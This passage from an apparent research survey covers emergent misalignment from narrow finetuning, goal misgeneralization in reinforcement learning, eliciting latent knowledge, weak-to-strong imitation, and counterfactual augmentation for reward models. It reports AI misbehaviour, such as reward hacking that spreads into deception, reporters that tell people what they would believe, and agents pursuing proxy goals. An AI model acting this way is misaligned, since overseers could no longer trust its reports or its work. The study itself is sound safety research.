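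The persona feature exists before finetuning, but Wang and colleagues selected it by looking at models that had already become misaligned. Nadaf tried to find the structure before any finetuning. He gave a 14-billion-parameter model the same answers twice, presented once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a careful one. The differences between the model's activations lay in similar directions across four unrelated fields.

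Removing these directions throughout finetuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding these directions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. The addition result is more informative, because removing the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the removal result doesn't explain why the model generalized beyond that behaviour. All these figures come from one model.

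*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises two papers by Soligo, Turner and colleagues. In the first, they found that models trained on different narrow data sets develop nearly the same internal direction for misalignment. In the second, they argue that models learn the broad rule because the optimizer finds it more easily than the narrow one. Consistent with this, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule and found no strong runs that fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere, though such runs may exist.

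Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, challenge both the single direction and the general evil persona. They propose that misalignment spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. Before finetuning, they recorded the model's activations *h*(*x*) for each test prompt *x* and the average activation *h̄* for the training prompts. The distance is

$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\bigl(h(x),\,\bar{h}\bigr)$$

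They then finetuned six models on four kinds of harmful data, in 12 combinations, and tested them on 822 real user requests that a model could answer harmfully. Prompts closer to the training data got more harmful answers. The average rank correlation was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before finetuning.

Here the pretrained model's own similarity structure predicts where learned behavior spreads, consistent with the theory of Lang and colleagues. But the correlation overstates how well similarity predicts the response to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer of each model. In the three advice data sets, prompts closer to the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer and could explain part of the correlation. This objection does not apply to the insecure code data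 set, where Li and colleagues found no strong link between closeness and open-endedness.

The form of the data also had a large effect. Bad medical advice produced far less misalignment when the researchers rewrote it as computer code with the same content. Across their tests of format, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. The internal directions were very similar for medical and financial advice (a cosine similarity of 0.77 in one model) but unrelated for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%.

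Li and colleagues also instructed models to act evil, and found no consistent link between harmfulness and distance. They conclude that finetuning doesn't give a model a general evil persona. The result is good evidence against a complete change of character, but a persona feature could still be involved if finetuning activates it more strongly on familiar kinds of prompt.

Distance also fails to predict the effect of small changes. Adding a few random tokens, the fragments of text a model reads, to the end of a question could move its average harmfulness score across a range of 52 to 74 points out of 100. These models are therefore far from robust in the sense that Lang and colleagues' theory requires.

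*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes in its title that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues' results count against this as a full explanation. After finetuning on wrong answers, a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

Two papers also cast doubt on how uniform and stable the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared 104 finetuned models and found that the usual single score left 40.5% of the variation in their behaviour profiles unexplained, which makes one broad concept of misalignment less plausible. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to minor properties of the data. A few good examples seemed to restore alignment almost at once, mostly because their answers differed in length. That raises a question about a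 similar result from Wang and colleagues, who restored alignment with 120 examples of secure code, though with a different model and data.

### Measuring salience in advance

One direct way to measure salience is to give a pretrained model an ambiguous task and see which feature it uses. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) prompted models with solved examples whose answers could be explained by either of two features. On sentiment data, two versions of GPT-3 showed a strong bias toward sentiment over sentence length or the presence of the word "food". On pairs of sentences, the original version tended to use word overlap, while the version trained to follow instructions tended to use meaning, so salience can change after pretraining.

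A preference measured this way is independent of a later failure only if it also predicts the model's behaviour on other data. On Civil Comments, the GPT-3 models had no clear preference, whereas Canavan and colleagues found that toxicity dominated. These results do not contradict each other, because the models and methods differed, but they suggest that a preference found in one setting may not carry over to another.

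Lovering and colleagues showed that extractability predicts how much evidence a model needs, but extractability alone may not explain why the professor's answer did more damage than extra exclamation marks in the arithmetic test. Nobody has reported the MDL of either cue, but the exclamation marks may well be easier to extract, because they are visible on the surface, while matching the professor's answer to one of two solutions requires comparing numbers. The word "sun" raises the same difficulty, because it was easy to detect but there was no reason for the model to use it.

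Salience seems to cover two properties: how easily a model can extract a feature and how strongly it connects that feature with the question. Minimum description length (MDL) measures the first. To measure the second, researchers would have to record how closely the model follows each feature on one set of inputs, then use that record to predict which distractor it will follow on another. Both measurements need examples where the intended feature and the distractor point to different answers, so developers can test only distractors that someone already suspects.

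## From shortcut learning to goal misgeneralization

Most of the students so far have been classifiers, so a wrong generalization produced a wrong label. Reinforcement learning trains an *agent*, a system that tries out actions in an environment, and makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. An agent that generalizes wrongly can use the skills it has learned to bring about the wrong outcome.

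*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines *goal misgeneralization* for an agent trained to maximize a reward *R*. It occurs when the agent still acts capably in a new environment but appears to optimize a different reward *R′*, and so gets little reward under *R*. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent does nothing sensible.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extend the definition to any learned model. They also require that the model be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would be enough, but that its behaviour fit some other goal instead. Behaviour fits a goal if an observer can view it as performing well at that goal, so the model doesn't need an internal representation of the goal.

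In one example of goal misgeneralization, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always used a wrong order. The agent followed the new bot skilfully and was penalised repeatedly, even though its observations included the penalties. Acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

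The reward in this example was correct throughout, which distinguishes goal misgeneralization from *goal misspecification*, where the reward is a poor stand-in for what the designer wants. Unlike an agent with a misspecified goal, which scores well on the reward it was given, a misgeneralizing agent scores badly.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always at the right end. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level.

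In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. An untrained program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The 3.6-point difference could come from the trained agent avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

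Armstrong and colleagues were promoting their company's method, so they had a reason to make the standard agent look weak. They also scored the game differently from Langosco and colleagues, though they report that one of the earlier paper's authors found their scoring reasonable. The earlier results suggest that the agent didn't completely ignore the coin, since it missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it.

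Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more such levels reduced it further. These levels act as counterexamples to a shortcut. Smaller variations helped less in another game, where a mouse learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A few clear exceptions may therefore help more than many slight ones, although the two games also differ in other ways.

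### How the two failures correspond

Goal misgeneralization has the same parts as coverage expansion along the wrong similarity structure. The table pairs the corresponding parts, using the example of a weak supervisor that labels only the Waterbirds pictures in which the bird's type matches the background.

| Coverage expansion | In Waterbirds | Goal misgeneralization | In CoinRun |
|---|---|---|---|
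| Covered inputs | Pictures where bird and background match | Training situations | Levels with the coin at the end |
| Spurious feature | Background | Proxy goal | Reaching the right-hand end |
| Uncovered inputs where the two rules differ | Landbirds over water | New situations where the two goals differ | Levels with the coin elsewhere |
| Wrong label | "Waterbird" for a landbird | Competent pursuit of the wrong end | Running past the coin |

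Salience also matters for agents. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then put two objects in a new maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. Shape usually had more influence than colour in the 12 agents trained on a single object, each tested on 276 pairs. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in a different maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so neither feature seems to have more influence in general.

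Brown and Young also trained many agents on one object and then a second. The agents still tended to pursue features of the first object, even when the second object didn't share them. When the two objects shared a feature, such as the colour red, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent learned much less about the new shape. Similarly, in the linear model with one large and one small feature, the small feature gained little weight once the large one had removed most of the error.

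The correspondence breaks down because an agent's actions affect which inputs it meets, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't change the next photograph. In one of the grid games that Shah and colleagues built, an agent earned reward by collecting apples and could pick up shields against monsters. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, agents often destroyed all the monsters, and the agent trained on 25-step episodes then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. By destroying the monsters, it had created a situation that its training didn't cover. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had already experienced periods without monsters and did not have this problem.

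In another game, the agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. While the agent was still bad at chopping, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became good at chopping, it cut down nearly every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers changed the game so that trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent cut down every tree and the forest never recovered. Because an agent's inputs depend on what it has already done, a developer can't measure the harm with a fixed set of test inputs, as they could for a classifier.

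### What behaviour reveals about a goal

In normal CoinRun levels, an agent that runs past the coin might be heading right or heading for the end wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. Their method trains an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall, and the coin made no noticeable difference to them. If the actor had followed the critic, it would have stayed at the wall, but in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

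So the actor and the critic had learned different proxies, neither of which was the coin. "The agent's goal is to go right" summarizes the agent's behavior well, but it does not describe everything in the network.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test of whether behaviour is goal-directed. It compares how well two kinds of model explain an agent's path, one that heads for some goal and one that follows fixed responses to its surroundings. On artificial paths in a grid, the test gave a probability of over 99.9% that the behaviour was goal-directed for paths that imitated goal misgeneralization, and 7% for paths that imitated a capability failure. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments.

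Brown and Young tested something easier, which is whether an agent's choices are consistent with one another. They gave each object *A* a score *s*(*A*) and modelled the choice between two objects as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s(A)-s(B))}}$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the object pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Training did not require this consistency, because most training mazes contained only one object. A short list of scores can therefore summarize the agent's behaviour, but this does not show that the network contains those scores.

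A "goal" in this sense can be very simple. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which the model asked the user for two unknown values and then added them. When the new problem was 6 + 2, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering. The researchers describe its misgeneralized goal as asking at least one question first. Saying that the model copied the format of the examples would be just as accurate, and this test doesn't distinguish between the two descriptions.

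### Training on the situations with the most regret

A few exceptions in training aren't always enough, because ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes average reward and rare situations barely affect the average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem. Suppose the best possible score in every maze is 1, and the cheese is away from the usual corner in 1% of mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the agent is within 0.02 of the best average, this agent meets the criterion, but it can fail almost everywhere in a world where the cheese is usually elsewhere.

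Their alternative uses *regret*, the best achievable score in a situation minus the agent's score. If *V**(*θ*) is the best score in maze *θ* and *V*(*π*, *θ*) is the score of an agent with policy *π*, training looks for

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\theta}\,\bigl[V^*(\theta) - V(\pi,\theta)\bigr]$$

An adversary chooses the mazes where the agent's regret, the gap between its score and the best possible score, is largest. If the agent always goes to the corner, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner, and those mazes then dominate training. A perfect agent has zero regret in every maze, so an agent whose worst-case regret is within 0.02 of the minimum scores within 0.02 of the best possible in every maze the adversary can choose. It therefore cannot seriously misgeneralize in any of them.

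Real adversaries are less thorough. In two of the three games, agents given ordinary training on random mazes misgeneralized unless at least about 10% of the levels separated the true goal from the proxy. In the third, 1% was enough. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%. The most advanced of these methods was robust in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

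However, that version found the best possible score with a program that solved each maze, and developers rarely have such a program for a real task. When the same method had to estimate the best score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests, because high scores there were hard to reach by chance. If no training level separated the goals, the adversary could help only by editing levels to create some that did.

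Minimax regret also assumes that the reward is correct in the situations the adversary finds, which limits its use under weak supervision. It can make good use of rare exceptions only when they are labeled correctly. If an adversary finds a landbird over water on which two students disagree, a supervisor that can't label such pictures still can't tell which student is right.

### Predicting the supervisor instead of the truth

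Any student that learns from a supervisor's labels can learn to predict what the supervisor would say as a proxy for what is true, since the two match on every input where the supervisor is right. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, study this proxy through a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault.

One part of the system, the *predictor*, forecasts what a camera will show if the system takes a given series of actions. People watch the forecast and judge whether the diamond is safe. But some actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the diamond would still look safe in the forecast. The predictor must represent the tampering in some way to forecast the picture correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a second part, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal computation and answer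 questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply reliable answers only for simple cases, where they understand everything that happens.

Two very different reporters could fit those answers:

- **The direct translator** takes the predictor's own model of what is happening and converts it into terms that people use.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

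If every training label is right, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training and have the same training loss. When people can't detect the tampering, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 20 of 1,000 training questions, a perfect simulator fits all 1,000 labels and a perfect translator only 980. More labels from the same people would add more such mistakes. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce, but they reject the method because they want one that works even in the worst case.

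The supervisor's opinion is a harder proxy to remove than the background of a photograph. A developer can break the link between background and bird by collecting pictures of landbirds over water. But the developer can separate the supervisor's opinion from the truth only with correct labels for inputs the supervisor gets wrong, and those labels have to come from someone or something better than the supervisor.

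Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Even if all the feedback is correct, no feedback-based training method that depends only on a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, meaning one that reports its own beliefs. In their example, an AI system receives measurements of temperature, rain and wind and answers questions about the weather. The developers have no measurement of sunshine, so their feedback cannot depend directly on whether the sun shone.

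The theorem rules out certainty but does not establish how often training would produce a dishonest system. It also does not exclude methods that examine the model's internals, such as the probes that Mallen and colleagues trained on easy questions, which were often correct when the model's own answer was wrong.

Misspecification and misgeneralization become harder to distinguish when the supervisor is fallible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. The report calls this misspecification, which makes sense if the evaluators rewarded wrong answers. If all the rewarded answers had been right and the system later told people whatever they would believe, the same behaviour would be misgeneralization.

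### Copying the supervisor's errors

Researchers can measure imitation in the weak-to-strong experiments because they have true labels for checking both models. Burns and colleagues found that when a student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so the fall can't be explained by repetition, the cause of ordinary overfitting. The student must have been learning the supervisor's pattern of errors.

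Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 points on the language tasks. Finding that moment requires true labels, so this isn't a usable method. Stopping when agreement with the pseudolabels was highest captured only about a third of the gain on language tasks.

The researchers also counted how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer. Agreement was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right on 70% of inputs and the student agrees with it on 80%, they must share wrong answers on at least 10% of inputs, a third of the supervisor's errors. Some shared errors may arise because both models find the same questions hard, so agreement alone can't show that the student is predicting its supervisor.

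Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that the mistakes of smaller models are hard for pretrained models to reproduce, at least with limited data. In initial experiments with artificial errors, students did better when the errors were harder to imitate. Burns and colleagues warned that human errors may be easier to imitate, in which case a larger student could instead be better at simulating humans.

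### When the student's own answer is wrong

To reduce imitation, Burns and colleagues used the *confidence loss*, an extra training term that reinforces the student's own answers. With their smallest supervisor and largest student, it raised the median PGR on language tasks to nearly 80%. It reduced the student's agreement with the supervisor mainly on inputs where the supervisor was wrong. In a few of the most successful cases, the student matched the true labels more often than it matched the pseudolabels it had trained on.

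A simplified version with two classes shows how such a term works. Suppose the student's answer differs from the pseudolabel, and *p* is the probability it gives to its own answer. If the pseudolabel has weight 1 − *a* and the student's answer has weight *a*, the loss on this input is

$$L = -(1-a)\log(1-p) - a\log p$$

which is smallest at *p* = *a*. With *a* = 0.7, the student settles at 70% confidence and keeps its answer. With *a* = 0.3, its confidence falls below one half, and it switches to the pseudolabel.

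The true label doesn't appear in this expression, so the term preserves the student's wrong answers as readily as its right ones. Suppose a student already classifies birds by background, and its supervisor correctly labels a few landbirds over water. Those labels are the only evidence against the shortcut, and a strong confidence loss would let the student keep its own predictions despite them. If the student has instead become a human simulator, its predictions always match its supervisor's labels, so the term would only make it more confident in those predictions.

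Burns and colleagues didn't test this account directly, but their results fit it. The confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students. It also helped little or did harm on some data sets where larger models performed worse even with true labels, and where a large student's own answers are therefore least likely to be worth preserving. Liu and colleagues found that the confidence loss helped a student with a biased supervisor on Waterbirds, presumably because the student's pretrained features were more reliable than the supervisor's labels.

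### Learning to exploit the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model can exploit a supervisor's errors in assigning reward instead of learning the intended behaviour. This is called *reward hacking*. For example, a model might pass the tests for a piece of code without solving the problem. On the training tasks, this is misspecification, because the hack does earn the reward. How a model trained to hack behaves on other tasks is again a question of generalization.

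Wang and colleagues, who traced the broad effects of narrow training to a "toxic persona" feature, also finetuned GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking in code. On their main test of misalignment, neither this model nor a comparison model trained on similar examples without hacking gave any misaligned answers. Training on wrong advice had made the same model broadly misaligned, so the effects of training on hacking seemed to spread much less. But the toxic persona feature was more active in the hacking model on the same test questions. They suspected subtler effects, so they tested for deception on three further data sets and concluded that reward hacking does cause some misaligned behaviour.

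They call the more active feature suggestive evidence of an early warning. A reliable warning would have to predict later misbehaviour in models whose answers still look normal, and a single pair of models can't establish that it does. The hacking model also learned from ready-made examples, and a model that discovers hacks during reinforcement learning might generalize differently. Neither the hacking model's answers nor the active feature shows that it has a goal of obtaining reward.

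## Counterfactual data augmentation

Every correctly labelled picture of a landbird over water is evidence against sorting birds by background, but such pictures are rare and a weak supervisor may skip them. *Counterfactual data augmentation* is one way to make more of them. It changes one aspect of a labelled input, gives the new version the label it should now have, and trains the student on both versions.

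The edits come in two kinds. A *label-flipping* edit changes what determines the label and leaves everything else alone, such as rewriting a negative film review to make it positive. A *label-preserving* edit changes something irrelevant to the label, such as replacing the forest behind a landbird in a photo with a lake.

### What each kind of edit removes

Suppose a spurious cue matches the label on 95% of inputs in a two-class task, and an editor gives every input a partner with the same cue but the opposite label. The cue matches a partner's label only when it contradicts the original's, so it matches on 95% of the originals and 5% of the partners. Overall, it matches on (95 + 5)/2 = 50% of inputs and no longer predicts the label by itself, even if the editor didn't know the cue existed.

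The same calculation applies to every feature that editors leave unchanged, including useful ones. Suppose two core features each match the label on 90% of inputs. If editors always change the first to fit the new label, its match rate rises to (90 + 100)/2 = 95%, while the second's falls to (90 + 10)/2 = 50%.

With label-preserving edits, only the edited feature loses its correlation with the label. The table shows the percentage of inputs on which each feature matches the label.

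| Feature | Before editing | After flipping edits to core feature 1 | After preserving edits to the known cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known spurious cue | 95 | 50 | 50 |
| Spurious cue nobody has noticed | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Core feature 1 | 90 | 95 | 90 |
| Core feature 2 | 90 | 50 | 90 |

Label-flipping edits therefore stop unnoticed cues from predicting the label, but they do the same to any core feature that nobody thought to change. These figures apply only if every input has an edited counterpart. If only a tenth of the inputs have one, a cue that matched the label 95% of the time before the edits still matches it 87% of the time.

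### Rewritten film reviews

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowdworkers to rewrite 2,500 IMDb film reviews. The workers had to reverse the opinion, keep the text coherent and change nothing unnecessarily. One worker replaced "worst" with "wildest" in a remark about a scene and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Each rewrite took about five minutes and cost $0.65. The researchers rejected roughly 2% of the rewrites, mostly because the opinion hadn't changed or the text was spam.

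They then compared two training sets of about 3,400 reviews. One contained only originals, and the other contained 1,700 originals and their rewritten versions. The table shows accuracy in percent, with training on originals alone before the arrow and training on the mixture after it.

| Model | Original reviews | Rewritten reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on word counts | 85.1 → 83.7 | 54.3 → 87.3 | 81.8 → 87.6 |
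| Bi-LSTM (reads words in sequence) | 80.4 → 81.5 | 59.6 → 92.0 | 78.0 → 86.2 |
| BERT | 90.2 → 88.5 | 86.1 → 95.1 | 85.3 → 89.4 |

The large gains on rewritten reviews are partly due to the same pool of workers writing both the training and test rewrites. Rewrites also have a recognizable style, and BERT could tell them from originals 77% of the time. Reviews from other sources are a fairer test. Across five models and three sources (Amazon, Twitter and Yelp), the mixture did better in 14 of 15 comparisons.

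The linear classifier trained on either version alone treated "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one. Workers had no reason to change these words, so each appeared equally often under both labels in the combined data and stopped predicting sentiment.

### Core features that editors leave alone

The results on natural language inference were much less encouraging. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that training on edited sentence pairs was no more useful than training on the same number of ordinary pairs, and could make models less robust on difficult examples.

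Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, trace this to a lack of variety in the edits. In one of their examples, the first sentence describes a lady next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. It implies the second sentence, that the two children are eating something. An editor can make the second sentence false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If editors always change the verb, the number appears equally often under both labels, like core feature 2 in the table, and the model learns to ignore it.

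Joshi and He formalize the problem with a linear model in which the core and spurious features are equally informative. Let *a* be the share of the core features' strength (their squared mean) that belongs to the features editors change. The error is the mean squared difference from the predictions of an ideal model, on data where the spurious features no longer predict the label. Working this out under the assumptions they list gives

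$$\text{without edits: } \frac{1}{6} \qquad\qquad \text{with edits: } \frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$$

The error is zero if editors change every core feature, but it is 0.3, nearly twice the error without augmentation, if they change only a quarter of the core signal. The errors with and without augmentation are equal at *a* = 1/2. Joshi and He give a higher threshold, about 0.77, but under either threshold, incomplete edits can increase the error.

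To test this on real edits, they sorted pairs of original and edited sentences by the type of change. They then trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT but pretrained on more text, on one type at a time. Each training set had 700 originals and their edited versions, while the baseline had 1,400 ordinary examples. The table gives mean accuracy in percent over five runs.

| Training data | Tested on insertions | Tested on word swaps | Tested on changed quantities | Tested on negation |
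|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 74.9 | 75.2 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Inserted words or phrases | 79.3 | 67.8 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Swapped words | 68.6 | 79.7 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Replaced phrases | 76.4 | 77.1 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on insertions improved performance on insertions but hurt it on the other three types. Training on phrase replacements transferred better, probably because they cover many kinds of change.

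On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, training on one type of edit often helped with others. Training on swapped words, for instance, raised accuracy on changed quantities from 61.0% to 70.8%. The proportion of edits may explain part of the difference from the sentence-pair experiment. Only 683 of the 9,427 BoolQ training examples were edits, so if a core feature matched the label 90% of the time before and the edits left it unchanged, it would still match about 84% of the time. In the sentence-pair experiment, half the examples were edits, which is enough to bring such a feature down to 50%.

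Joshi and He also found that accuracy on MNLI rose as they included more types of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed. Adding more edited data helped only up to about 2,000 examples, after which ordinary data did better. BERT was about as accurate on MNLI with edited data as with ordinary data (60.2% against 59.7%), but RoBERTa, the stronger pretrained model, was less accurate with edited data (70.0% against 73.8%).

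Editing can strengthen a shortcut. Sentence pairs with a negation word were already more likely to be contradictions, and this correlation was stronger in the edited data. On a test that adds an irrelevant negation to each pair, accuracy was 57.5% after training on ordinary data and 49.6% after training on edited data.

Film reviews may suit the method better because they contain many expressions of opinion. A worker has to change most of them to make the new review coherent, so fewer core features stay untouched. In a one-line sentence pair, changing a single word is enough. The edits to reviews also varied between workers. When two workers rewrote the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only about 26%. Larger edits may also help by leaving fewer core features untouched. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) generated looser rewrites of whole reviews,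 which in some settings worked better than the minimal edits people wrote by hand.

### Reward models trained on mismatched prompts

Reward models learn from hundreds of thousands of response pairs, too many for people to rewrite. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) instead pair existing responses with other prompts. They label a response written for the prompt as better than one that wasn't, and label two responses written for other prompts as a tie. They therefore know each label from how they built the example.

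A long, neatly formatted response is now rejected whenever it appears with the wrong prompt, so format and length become poor predictors of preference. The preferred response was the longer one about 60% of the time in the original data, and the augmented data was much better balanced. The full method would add 14 examples for each original. To reduce computation, Liu, Xiong and colleagues took a random half of these and kept only those that an ordinary reward model clearly misranked or ranked with low confidence, which increased the training set from 700,000 examples to 2.4 million.

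They also used each reward model to choose the best of 64 responses. The average length of the chosen responses fell from 2,992 characters to 1,770, and their length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 40.5% to 62.8%. The tied examples contributed little to the result. Without them, a chatbot trained on the reward model's judgements scored slightly lower on one benchmark and slightly higher overall on another.

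*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found the approach effective. But RRM assumes that any quality of a response that doesn't depend on the prompt is an artifact. A polite refusal written for one dangerous request may suit another equally well, yet RRM labels it the loser because it was written for a different prompt. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a related problem in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. Their method rewards responses from which a decoder can reconstruct the prompt, and they had to switch this term off for some safety examples because safe refusals looked off-topic.

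### Reward models trained on edited qualities

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that prompts a language model to identify which qualities make an answer to a given question good, such as factual accuracy or relevance. The language model then rewrites answers to improve or damage one quality at a time. The improved version is labeled better than the original, and the original better than the damaged version. Crome also pairs the two answers in a comparison with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, which discourages the reward model from relying on side effects of the edits, such as extra length.

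Both papers report accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known preferences. The table gives their results in percent for the same pretrained model, Gemma-2-9B, and the same way of comparing responses.

| Experiment and reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM paper, ordinary training | 97.8 | 51.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 80.6 |
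| RRM paper, RRM | 96.5 | 65.6 | 83.9 | 90.6 | 84.2 |
| Crome paper, ordinary training | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 | 81.2 |
| Crome paper, RRM | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 | 82.5 |
| Crome paper, Crome | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 | 87.8 |

RRM improves results on hard chat examples in both papers, but its effects on safety and on reasoning each differ in direction between the two. The training data differed, so this isn't a failed replication, but it makes RRM's benefits in any one category look less dependable. Crome's average score was 1.1 to 5.5 points higher than RRM's in all six comparisons, though it did worse on hard chat in three of them. When inputs were reworded or otherwise altered, Crome beat the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of change. Crome's own developers ran these tests, and they had to reconstruct the one for altered inputs because nobody had released it.

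Crome depends on the language model listing the right qualities. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with a smaller open model, Crome's average lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6. But an incomplete list should do less damage here than in a classifier. Training on a pair depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a quality that both answers share mostly cancels out, and the pair provides no evidence about it. In a classifier, a label-flipping pair provides evidence against a quality that both examples share.

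There is some reason to distrust lists of qualities. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied rubrics used directly as rewards and found that most of the weight went to criteria that required a response to include something, such as a topic or a disclaimer. Training improved scores on these criteria, but responses became longer and made more incorrect claims. The paper calls this evidence correlational, but a Crome list with the same slant would train a reward model to give more weight to coverage than to truth.

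### Who can label the edited input

All of these methods need a source of correct labels for the edited inputs. A weak supervisor that relabels its own edits can reinforce its own shortcut. For example, replacing "incredible" with "horrible" in the "incredible burden" review would change the keyword rule's label from positive to negative. If every covered review were paired with a copy edited this way, all other words would appear equally often with each pseudolabel, and only the two keywords would be useful predictors.

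A label-preserving edit requires less knowledge, because the new version inherits its label. It can be useful even when nobody knows the label, since the student can be trained to give both versions the same answer. But the editor still has to judge correctly what is irrelevant. For example, someone might treat the number in the textbook proof that √3 is irrational as a detail, replace it with 8, and keep the label "correct". That would teach the student to accept the false step that 8 divides n whenever it divides n².

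With chatbot responses, the judgement is often a matter of degree. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made responses longer, vaguer, more technical, more flattering or more list-like in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, and trained reward models to reject the altered versions. The models' disagreement with human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. But in the original training data, when only one of the two responses had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. A blanket penalty on lists would therefore remove some of what people want.

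Developers increasingly rely on rules or other models to check the edits. *DynaCF* (2026) uses simple substitutions instead of free rewriting by a language model, and for mathematics and code it discards any edit that changes a number or another key element. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) deals with opinions about particular aspects of a product or service. Its validated edits raised accuracy on counterfactual test pairs from 62.8% to 74.6%, while edits from a prompt alone reached 68.7%. Accuracy on ordinary examples rose by only about one percentage point.

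Poor edits can lower accuracy, as edits from a rival method did on both classification tasks in *Macro* (2026), by 0.8% and 2.2%. The model that decides whether an edit has flipped the label can also be wrong, so *Truth or Twist?* (2025) studies how to choose it. When people can't judge the inputs themselves, that model is another weak supervisor.

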